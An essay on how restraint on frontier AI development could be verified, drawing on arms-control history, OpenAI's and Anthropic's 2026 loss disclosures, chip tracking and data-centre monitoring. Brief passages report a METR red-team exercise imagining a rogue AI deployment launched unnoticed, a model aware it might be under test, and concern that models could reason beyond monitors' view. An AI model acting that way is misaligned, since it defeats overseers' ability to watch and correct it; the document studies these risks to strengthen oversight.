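The inspectors had to reconstruct what had happened. According to Iraq Inquiry documents, UNSCOM, the UN commission in charge of disarming Iraq, could not account for about 16,000 empty munitions and 550 filled with mustard gas, mainly because Iraq had destroyed weapons in secret. Iraq made the inspectors' work harder by coaching its staff for six years to support a false account of the missile launchers, according to UN inspectors' testimony published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Richard Butler, who led UNSCOM, said that where banned weapons had existed, the inspectors had to "verify positively"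 that they were gone, a standard Iraq could rarely meet without records.

Iraq had probably told the truth about most of the destruction. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group found no banned weapons. Its head, Charles Duelfer, concluded that Iraq's capability had been "essentially destroyed in 1991", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.N. officials say report ignored plans to monitor Iraqi weapons*. Before the invasion, Iraq had spent 12 years under sanctions, and the unaccounted-for munitions had become part of the argument for war.

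But Iraq broke the requirement for supervision when it destroyed the weapons in secret. UNSCOM (1999) reported that Iraq's disclosures had never been complete, and that Iraq acknowledged having limited them in 1991 to keep banned weapons and capabilities. The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam Hussein had wanted to preserve the ability to rebuild. Inspectors therefore had good reason to doubt him when he said there were no records to show. In Dye's model, people think worse of a silent party when they are confident that it has evidence, as inspectors had good reason to be about Iraq.

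The inspections also provided evidence in Iraq's favour. The Project on Defense Alternatives argued in 2003 that confidence should have risen after more than 2,000 inspections found no hidden stores. The inspections reduced the doubt, but they couldn't show what had happened to each missing shell.

### American instruments at a Soviet test site

In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying that the Soviet Union had just finished introducing a new generation of warheads and that nobody could verify a moratorium. Von Hippel, a physicist who advised Soviet scientists at the time, disputes the second point. In 1979 a seismic array in Norway had detected a half-kiloton explosion at the Soviet test site, 4,000 kilometres away, even during a distant earthquake.

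On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. American scientists arrived in Kazakhstan with portable instruments six weeks later. The permanent instruments, in boreholes about 90 metres deep, would be able to detect explosions equivalent to a few tons of TNT, according to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The group expected to spend $2.4 million in the first year.

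The project was private only on the American side. The CPSU Central Committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) shows that the Soviet leadership formally backed it on 9 July and told the Communist Party's propaganda department to publicise it. Some Politburo members objected to the one-sided openness. Evgeny Velikhov, the physicist who had arranged the project, later told von Hippel that when Gorbachev raised doubts, he had replied that the Americans were already there.

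The Soviet Union claimed that it was not testing nuclear weapons. Outsiders checked this with instruments they had chosen and brought themselves, so they didn't have to trust Soviet records, but they still needed Soviet permission to stay. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, and a new agreement that June moved the monitoring stations elsewhere.

The US government was slower to open its own site. It refused to let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed Nevada stations unless they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of its preferred measuring method. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, but Congress dropped the measure before it became law. Official cooperation followed in April 1988, when the US Geological Survey and a group of American universities joined the Soviet Academy in a programme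 to set up about 20 stations in the Soviet Union. In *The Politics of Verification*, van der Vink and Paine (1993) credit the private stations with showing that Moscow would accept such instruments.

Most of these accounts come from people who took part, including Paine, who worked for the NRDC. The accounts may overstate the project's influence, since relations between the two countries were improving for many other reasons. Van der Vink and Paine themselves argue that Washington objected mainly because it wanted to keep testing, not because of verification.

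Missing data can make a compliant country look guilty. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. It estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. But hot rock under Nevada weakens the waves, so an explosion of the same size looks larger elsewhere. When the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device in Alaska in 1965, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons. American analysts corrected for this in their Soviet estimates, but only by about half as much as the data suggested. With the best correction, the Soviet results were consistent with tests at or below the limit. The treaty provided for an exchange of data that would have helped settle the question, but only after ratification, which the United States put off. The exchange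 took place in 1988.

Velikhov later invited Americans to two other sites that had aroused suspicion. At Krasnoyarsk in 1987, the visitors saw a large radar that the United States said violated a treaty on missile defence. They concluded that it was designed to give early warning of an attack, but the treaty banned early-warning radars at that location. The Soviet Union later admitted the breach and began tearing the radar down. At Sary Shagan in 1989, they inspected what the Pentagon had described as a laser for missile defence and found only low-powered equipment. The visits helped to confirm one accusation and refute another, and they were informative because the Americans' suspicions had determined which sites were worth seeing.

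### When unchecked openness was enough

Six selected cases can't establish a general rule, and the selection is skewed. Outsiders know about the Soviet biological programme because people talked, but a false declaration that nobody exposed could not appear on the list. True but unremarkable declarations also attract little study. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) examine a wider set of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. They find that the parties to two-country treaties inspect each other in 95 per cent of cases, while treaties with many members often use an international body. But their data cover how treaties arrange inspections, not how often unchecked declarations turn out to be false.

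The 1991 withdrawals suggest that unverified openness can be enough when each side wants to take the step anyway and could tolerate some cheating by the other. Limits on the most advanced AI would probably meet neither condition. Governments value a lead in AI far more than they valued ageing nuclear artillery, and a country that held back while its rival trained in secret could lose a great deal. Unverified pledges might still work for systems that both governments consider more dangerous than useful.

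South Africa's records were convincing partly because staff wrote them to run a plant, years before anyone planned to show them to inspectors. The inspectors could also check them against uranium, electricity use and a second organisation's accounts. An AI developer that writes a log for publication knows from the start that outsiders will read it. Its electricity bills, chip-scheduling data and cloud providers' invoices are more like the South African records, and are worth keeping even if the developer never publishes them.

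A developer might also have to prove that it had deleted a forbidden model. South Africa and Iraq both destroyed sensitive material before inspectors could see it, but South Africa kept good accounts of its enriched uranium. The IAEA advised South Africa to destroy the remaining drawings and parts that could reveal how the weapons worked, and to keep the archive records for another three months in case of questions. A developer could likewise delete a model's weights while an outsider watched, but keep the logs of how and when it trained the model.

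## The disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 as a test

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published figures showing how well its models had learned to predict text in training, which AI companies normally keep secret. Anthropic published its own on 4 December, having announced in between that it was delaying its next large training run. The companies disclosed their figures without promising any restraint. Anthropic's delay is a form of restraint, but there is little published evidence for it. Readers can ask of each disclosure what exactly the company claims, what record supports it, what the date proves, what may be missing, and what the company would gain by misleading people.

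### OpenAI's loss figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw model predicts unseen text or code.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester repeats this for every token in the test text, then averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities. OpenAI calls the result log-perplexity. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), which means it typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026,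 scored 0.761, which corresponds to 47 per cent.

Two days later, METR's researchers analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). The paper describes 13 models' scores on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. The researchers fitted two straight lines to the scores. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

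The chart also includes an unreleased model that scored 0.732, but METR left it out of its fit. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70. From 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months at the new rate, or nearly a year and a half at the old one.

The faster fall may be partly specific to OpenAI. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once around March 2026 and quickly trained larger models. gw considers this the leading explanation and criticises METR for not including it.

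Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

Broader measures of ability haven't sped up as much. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use several output tokens, which might explain the mismatch. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis in a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

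### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that he was "responding in kind". In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and compared it with scores on a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of what finished models can do. The table gives some figures from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the article.

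| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.732 | Not published |
| Anthropic Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
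| Anthropic, unreleased (November 2026) | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's losses are about a third of OpenAI's, but this doesn't mean its models predict text three times as well. OpenAI used its own private code as the test, and some text is much easier to predict than other text. The companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, the average loss per token is 1.0 for a model that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and 0.8 for one that divides it into 1,250. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart doesn't correct for a change in how text was divided into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so even the early part of OpenAI's curve may be unreliable.

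A better comparison is how each company's curve changed over time. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year between March 2023 and February 2025, and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026, counting the November internal model. Its pace therefore increased by a factor of about 2.4, compared with seven for OpenAI, whose unreleased model METR didn't count. The comparison is rough, because equal falls in loss on different texts may not represent equal progress, but it somewhat supports gw's view that OpenAI was catching up.

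### What outsiders learned

The most useful new information was about unreleased models. Anthropic's chart shows three of them, from August, September and November 2026. The August model's loss was 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, which Anthropic released later. A foreign government that tracked only released models would have learned late that Anthropic had reached this level. It would also have missed the November model, the strongest that Anthropic uses internally.

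Outsiders also learned that they had been overestimating the size of Anthropic's training runs. 机器之心 reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, many of them far less. California and New York use that number as a threshold in their AI laws. An international limit of 10²⁶ would be easier to check than the much lower one in MIRI's draft, but it would have allowed most of these models, including some that advanced the frontier.

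OpenAI's chart adds numbers to what many people had suspected, that most of the company's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, came from the stages of training after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining improved little in that period. Outsiders could see that the products were getting better, but couldn't measure how much each stage contributed.

### How far to trust the figures

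In each chart, the company claims only that certain models got certain scores on a test it ran. Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's measurements without its test code and raw models. They can look for inconsistencies, such as a model with excellent abilities despite a surprisingly poor loss, but later training can explain many of those.

Publication makes later changes to the figures detectable. If OpenAI revised GPT-6.2 Astra's score to fit under a limit, anyone could compare the new number with the old chart. The publication date doesn't show when OpenAI made the measurements, or that they were accurate. OpenAI could make its record more useful by publishing a hash of the test code now, so that an auditor could later confirm that the company hadn't substituted harder code.

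Both companies decided which models to include in their charts, and an abandoned run or a secret project would leave no visible gap. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic also chooses what its longer reports omit. Cotra and colleagues discuss what other data would help interpret OpenAI's figures. The figures omit training compute, and Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against it. Compute data would help show whether OpenAI had found better methods or simply used more chips. For a restraint agreement, outsiders would also want a list of every large run, including those that never produced a usable model.

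The companies had little reason to make their losses look worse than they were. They might have wanted to impress investors and recruits, but publishing also risked helping competitors. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and Kaplan gave OpenAI similar information about Anthropic.

Pressure to publish also worked much as the economists' unravelling argument predicts. Companies routinely measure loss when they train large models, so a company that publishes nothing can't plausibly claim to have no figures. Mowshowitz called on Anthropic, Google and other developers to publish their figures, and Anthropic did so four days later. Other commentators then urged Google to follow.

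The charts are credible as rough histories of pretraining at two companies, and they gave outsiders information they had no other reliable way to get. They provide almost no evidence of restraint, because neither company claimed to be holding back and both curves were falling faster than before.

### Turning loss into a limit

Pachocki wants to use these measurements to restrain AI development. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. For example, companies might agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 on a shared test until they could reliably detect certain kinds of deception.

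Loss has some advantages for this purpose. It summarises broad ability in one number and doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary tests do. A company can also measure it before reinforcement learning, the later training stage that rewards a model for completing tasks and may make the model more dangerous. Pachocki himself notes that loss scores are hard to compare across companies, don't correspond to particular dangers, and miss progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

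The table supports Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1's capability score is 15.5 points higher. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to behave badly.

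Anthropic published some evidence that stronger pretraining could be the safer approach. In an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest of four recent models to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most aware that it might be in a test. OpenAI worries, by contrast, that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

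Cheating would also be easy. A company could make a model's loss look worse by changing the last part of pretraining or adding a second training objective, then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a worse figure wouldn't reduce sales. Making the finished model appear less capable is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its test results.

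*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because it would give the correct token a probability of zero. A less obvious trick could be enough to make a model appear to comply with a limit. To raise a true loss of 0.70 to an apparent 0.75, a developer would need to add 5 to the loss on one token in 100, which means cutting the model's probability for those tokens about 150-fold.

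Larsen and colleagues therefore argue that a limit would have to rely either on the companies' good faith or on competent technical auditors. The auditors would read the training algorithms and data, and might train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the company had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, a company might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, although this would change what its loss meant. Pachocki's article doesn't name anyone to settle such disputes.

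Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies could keep discovering better training methods while a limit was in force. Unless the agreement restricted that research too, the unused methods would accumulate. A company that broke the limit could then improve its models very quickly, so the temptation to cheat would grow the longer the limit lasted. A thief could also pass the methods to another developer.

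They would still welcome a limit, because it would slow development and the parties could amend it as problems emerged. They think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test for all the leading companies, and that people would probably notice flagrant cheating. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning but add capability scores, tests of whether models can evade monitors, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This doesn't look especially self-serving, since a cap on capability scores might bind Anthropic before OpenAI. (The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.)

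Loss could be a reasonable part of a limit if auditors chose the test text and ran the test themselves on the raw models. A voluntary chart is not enough, because a company has much more reason to distort its figures once a limit depends on them. Even the best test covers only models the auditors know exist.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security and alignment. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents this and other measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he proposes. Another is an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable.

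The announcement contains several claims, and an outsider in early December could confirm very few of them.

| Claim | What outsiders could confirm | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic had planned to start earlier | Nothing beyond its own statement | Training plans and chip reservations dated before the decision |
| It won't start before January | Nothing yet, unless an insider or a leak contradicted it | Logs covering all its chips, checked by someone with access to them |
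| It is using the time for security and alignment | Very little | Records of staff and computing time before and after the decision |
| New models wait 14 days before doing capabilities research | Only that Anthropic has promised this | The date each model finished training, and complete logs of who used it and for what |

The original schedule is the hardest of these to establish afterwards. A company whose chips arrived late, for instance, could present an unavoidable delay as restraint. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and the company could help rule it out by showing an auditor its earlier plans, ideally with hash commitments made before anyone proposed the delay.

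Proving that the run hasn't begun would require showing what the chips were doing in the meantime. The hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips described earlier could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in six weeks, more than most of this year's Claude models took to train. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so its chips will be in use whether or not it keeps its promise. An auditor would have to distinguish small experiments from the early stages of the main run, so Anthropic would first have to define when pretraining starts. Inspectors could date the start of this run by supplying a random number for its seed, but that wouldn't rule out another run that Anthropic hadn't mentioned.

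The announcement is still probably true. Many employees would know if the run had started, and a false statement by the chief executive would badly damage a company that recruits people partly on its reputation for safety. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, who might notice a contradiction, and the company would gain only a few weeks by lying. These are reasonable grounds to believe a modest promise, but they would be much weaker if the promise lasted for years and breaking it offered a decisive advantage.

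The delay also has little effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research, so it can start the postponed run with better methods and recover much of the lost time. The estimate is highly uncertain, but even a delay several times longer would give other countries little extra time to negotiate.

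### The 14-day wait

The forecasters expect more from the waiting period, if Anthropic continues to observe it. They estimate that following the rule throughout the period of rapid AI progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed law would initially set the wait at 60 to 90 days. The forecasters estimate that this would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in the models.

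This rule would be easier to break unnoticed than the promise to delay a training run. A single researcher could ask a new model to fix a bug in training code, which would take minutes and use hardly any computing power. Anthropic would also have to decide what counts as a new frontier model and how to classify work that helps both safety and capabilities. An auditor could settle most cases with access logs if the logs covered every copy of the model and recorded the purpose of each request. The auditor would also need to see the requests themselves, because a researcher could label capabilities work as safety testing.

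Anthropic deserves credit for accepting a disadvantage that its competitors haven't, and for describing the wait as an experiment. But a foreign government couldn't yet treat the rule as a verified limit. For example, Kaplan's chart includes a November model that Anthropic was already using internally, but outsiders can't tell from it when researchers first used the model to improve other models.

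If Anthropic keeps publishing its losses, the chart could provide a partial check on the longer delay. gw cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, so a run that began in mid-January would finish around mid-April or later. If a model with a much lower loss appeared in February, Anthropic would have to explain whether it had trained the model unusually quickly or started before January.

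## What published records add to inspection and monitoring

To find out whether Anthropic starts its next training run before January, an outsider would have to use sources Anthropic doesn't control to learn what its chips are doing. These could include chip makers' sales records, power meters, equipment on a data centre's cables, or people who work inside the company.

Baker and colleagues point out that a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose whichever breach is hardest to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of spotting a false entry in a developer's log but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden data centre. If publication raises the first figure to 99 per cent, a cheat who uses a hidden data centre still faces only a 20 per cent chance of discovery.

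### Counting the chips

The best defence against hidden data centres is to track the chips. In the system Baker and colleagues describe, owners declare their large clusters, and inspectors follow random samples of chips from the factory until they are destroyed. This works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Astral Codex Ten explains that for existing chips, investigators would have to work from the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

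Those records exist today, but they won't account for every chip. Even if investigators traced 98.5 per cent, as the AI Futures Project expects, about 300,000 of the 20.2 million chips counted in *How to Catch a GPU* would remain untraced. Many of these would be broken or scattered among small buyers. But if the untraced chips were as fast as H100s, a state that gathered a tenth of them could complete a run of nearly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

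Satellite images and electricity data can already help monitor large sites. An H100 draws about 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment can roughly double that. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a grid operator. A site with 320 H100s, enough for a run of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, needs less than half a megawatt and could pass for an ordinary factory.

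A state could put a data centre underground or underwater, or divide the work among many small sites. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and searches of suspect buildings as supplements. But hiding a site can create other evidence. Few companies know how to build data centres underwater, for example, and any of their employees might reveal the project.

### Monitoring a known data centre

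Inspectors who visit a data centre can count the chips, compare serial numbers and look for hidden rooms, but they can't see what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore judge that states couldn't verify limits on data-centre computation today.

Security features inside the chips could eventually allow the most precise checks. Some chips can already run a test on secret data without revealing the data to the tester. The UK's AI Security Institute has used this feature in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions, and a government may not trust a chip that its rival designed or made.

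Equipment outside the chips looks more practical because engineers can add it to existing data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026, proposes the following procedure:

1. Devices on the cables hash all the data that enters or leaves a group of servers. The operator keeps the data, and the foreign verifier receives only the hashes.
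2. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a sealed room inside the data centre.
3. At least three sets of computers in the room rerun the work and check it against the rules. The operator trusts one set, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the third.
4. The room releases a result only if the computers agree. If they find no problem, the verifier learns little more than that.

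This improves completeness, because the operator fails the check if any of the requested data is missing. The two governments also do not have to trust the same chip. Nuclear researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and have succeeded only with very simple circuits.

Guards and cameras would still be needed to stop anyone from running a cable around the devices. Training is harder to monitor this way than inference, because chips exchange much more data during training. The devices also can't detect a data centre where they haven't been installed.

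Power meters and similar sensors provide a cruder check. If a developer runs undeclared work, its declared jobs will seem unusually slow, or its chips will use more power than those jobs need. But these estimates have wide margins of error. Even if the error were only 2 per cent, a developer with the hypothetical fleet of 100,000 chips could hide six runs of 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, though not one run of 10²⁶.

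Engineers have tried most of this only on a small scale. The hardware designer Amodo is building a pilot with cable taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes the results, including failures. On 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues still described the available methods as varying in maturity.

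The target in MIRI's paper is equipment that takes weeks or months to install and costs less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the price of the hardware it monitors. Rodriguez and Cox report an estimate of 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre. Nobody has yet shown that a full-sized system can meet these targets.

Harack and colleagues estimate that preparation would take five years, while the AI Futures Project estimates one or two. The longer estimate is partly due to deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small data centres. Meeting either timeline depends on funding, and Baker and colleagues found that one leading kind of monitoring hardware had received only $4.1 million in research grants in 2024.

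### Evaluators and employees

Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work need no new technology, so Baker and colleagues consider them the methods most ready for use. Many people work on large models. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, but a hand-picked team for a secret project could be much smaller.

Companies can also voluntarily admit embedded evaluators now. In its early 2026 pilot, METR received access to four companies' most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. One tester also spent three weeks inside Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, his task was to imagine being an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue AI deployment unnoticed.

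An evaluator could adapt this exercise to a restraint agreement by imagining she was a manager who wanted to hide a training run, then finding out which logs, bills or colleagues would reveal it. This would show her more about how complete a company's records are than reading them would.

A foreign government would also care about the evaluator's terms of employment. If the company can dismiss her or edit her findings, she may reassure the public but will do much less to reassure Beijing. Under a stronger arrangement, both governments would approve her appointment, she could report suspected breaches directly to a joint body, and the company would have to explain any attempt to remove her. The United States and China have announced no such arrangement. Even with these protections, she could see only the company where she worked.

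Employees need protected channels too, and they need to know what their company has declared. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff read some of its declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. If everyone has these meetings, a whistleblower doesn't have to draw attention to herself by asking for one. Publishing the declarations would also let former employees and contractors read them.

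### What inspectors gain from a published record

A published record gives inspectors specific claims to test. In MIRI's procedure, the hashes alone don't show what kind of data they cover or where one file ends and another begins, so the operator can supply an index that matches hashes to jobs, with a detailed version for the sealed room and a vaguer one for the verifier. A published training log could help with the vaguer version. If the log lists a run on 2,000 chips from 3 to 10 March, inspectors can request data from those dates and check whether the power readings are consistent with that run.

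Published logs could also leave inspectors with fewer unexplained events. Suppose a year of monitoring detects 200 unusual events, such as power surges, and inspectors have time to investigate 40. Without a log, they can investigate one event in five. If a log plausibly explains 170 of the events, they can investigate all 30 that remain and still check ten of the explained ones.

This saves time, but it could also help a careful cheat that has logged a plausible explanation for its own surge. If inspectors check only ten of the 170 explained events, they have a 6 per cent chance of investigating that surge, compared with 20 per cent without a log. They should therefore still choose many of their cases at random, however convincing the log looks.

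Publication can also provide early warning. Outsiders can compare a published log with chip sales, building permits and job advertisements, and may notice a discrepancy months before the next inspection. But someone needs the right to investigate it, and many discrepancies will be innocent. MIRI's paper warns that an agreement could collapse if governments treat every technical fault as cheating, but that cheating will be harder to deter if cheats can blame everything on faults.

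Baker and colleagues suggest responding in steps, first asking for clarification and then moving on to a focused investigation, more intrusive monitoring or a temporary pause of the cluster. A developer with a detailed record could answer many of the early questions within hours.

Records can also cover the years before an agreement, which monitoring equipment can't do. Devices installed in 2028, for example, could not detect training done in 2026. South Africa's old plant records helped inspectors because they covered the years before inspections began.

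Published records could help settle whether a developer trained a forbidden model before or after MIRI's limits took effect. Governments could require every developer to publish hashes of all its large models just before the agreement begins, and the weights would stay secret throughout. A developer later caught with an unlisted model couldn't claim that the model was old unless it could show how it had made the model from a listed one by permitted changes.

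Finally, publishing gives companies practice in using the same formats. Inspectors can't compare two countries' records if only one counts a run's failed attempts. Companies that publish early can discover such differences before anyone mistakes them for cheating. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies verification methods and shared protocols as especially suitable for joint work. The test flights before the Open Skies Treaty came into force gave governments similar practice.

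### When secrecy works better

Inspectors can often confirm a claim without making the details public. For example, they could examine code in a sealed room to confirm that a run used only permitted methods, which would keep the code away from rivals and criminals. This would be especially useful for verifying restrictions on research.

It may also be easier for China to accept. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls on Chinese, American and other scientists to work out independent checks that don't expose model weights or trade secrets. This proposal is closer to MIRI's sealed room than to total research transparency, though one scholar's view isn't government policy.

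Inspectors may want to keep some of their methods secret too. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing part of the design so that experts can find its flaws, and withholding the rest so that cheaters can't prepare for it. Private discussion also gives governments a chance to resolve a false alarm before politicians commit to an accusation.

The disadvantage of confidential evidence is that everyone else has to trust the people who saw it. ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes that developers send the US government confidential quarterly figures on how far they have automated AI research. China would gain nothing from these figures unless the US government shared them.

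Companies could publish totals and keep their methods confidential. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that publishing industry-level technical figures is unlikely to change the balance between the United States and China, because most leading companies in both countries probably already know them. A company could therefore publish its chip counts and the computation used in each run, use hashes to commit to its remaining records, and show those records only to inspectors.

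### When publication is enough

How much evidence a government needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose it gains *B* by keeping the agreement if its rival complies, and loses *L* if its rival is cheating. If the chance of cheating is *s*, keeping the agreement is worthwhile on average when

(1 − *s*) × *B* > *s* × *L*

In the earlier example, a clean record left a 17 per cent chance that the developer was cheating. Relying on it would make sense only if the possible loss was less than about five times the gain. Adding a clean account of the chips reduced the chance to 2.6 per cent, which would justify risking a loss of up to 38 times the gain.

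In the table, stakes are low when a breach would make the other side lose a few weeks or a modest amount of money, and high when it could give the side that cheated a decisive advantage.

| Claim | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| A run took place | Publication alone is enough if readers can rerun parts of the training | Useful with outside checks, such as a rerun on computers that the inspectors trust |
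| Nothing exceeded a limit | Useful with outside checks, such as an auditor who compares the log with chip counts and power bills | Adds little until inspectors can trace the chips and monitor known sites, then useful as a baseline |
| Nothing began before a date | Useful with outside checks, such as an embedded evaluator who can see what the chips are doing | Adds little, because a cheat would leave the earlier run out of the log |
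| Nobody pursued a kind of research | Useful with outside checks, such as interviews with staff | Adds little, and the published methods could help a covert project |

These judgements apply to a single developer. The same claims about a whole country need outside checks even when the stakes are fairly low.

### Starting with openness

Some people favour starting with voluntary openness and adding verified limits once monitoring is ready. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that AI companies publish more about how they are automating research, and that the US government use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, so the two countries should improve safety in parallel. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that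 the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, which is consistent with Sheehan's view.

Companies might begin by publishing chip counts and compute totals in a common format, along with hashes of their other records. They could then admit embedded evaluators, while each country let the other test monitoring equipment in one data centre. Governments would then register their chips and install the equipment more widely. Limits would take effect only after the equipment had proved reliable.

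The historical evidence for this approach is mixed. The private seismic stations in Kazakhstan helped lead to official cooperation within two years. But members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to exchange forms, and the convention still has no inspectors.

The second example supports the serious objection that companies and governments may offer openness to avoid binding checks. A company can point to hundreds of pages of reports when legislators propose an audit. A government can welcome dialogue and published data while continuing a covert project. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire predicts that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. Such controls could leave a covert project with fewer chips, but they also encourage smuggling, which makes the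 chips harder to trace.

If a rival is acting in bad faith, a government should not rely on unverified limits, but it can still ask for records. It can also make it harder for the rival to use openness as a delaying tactic by tying each stage to a deadline for the next. A company's promise to publish could include a date by which it will host monitoring equipment. Governments could agree that either side may stop publishing sensitive material if the other hasn't admitted inspectors by a certain date. They would also have to pay for the monitoring equipment before the deadline, or there would be nothing to install.

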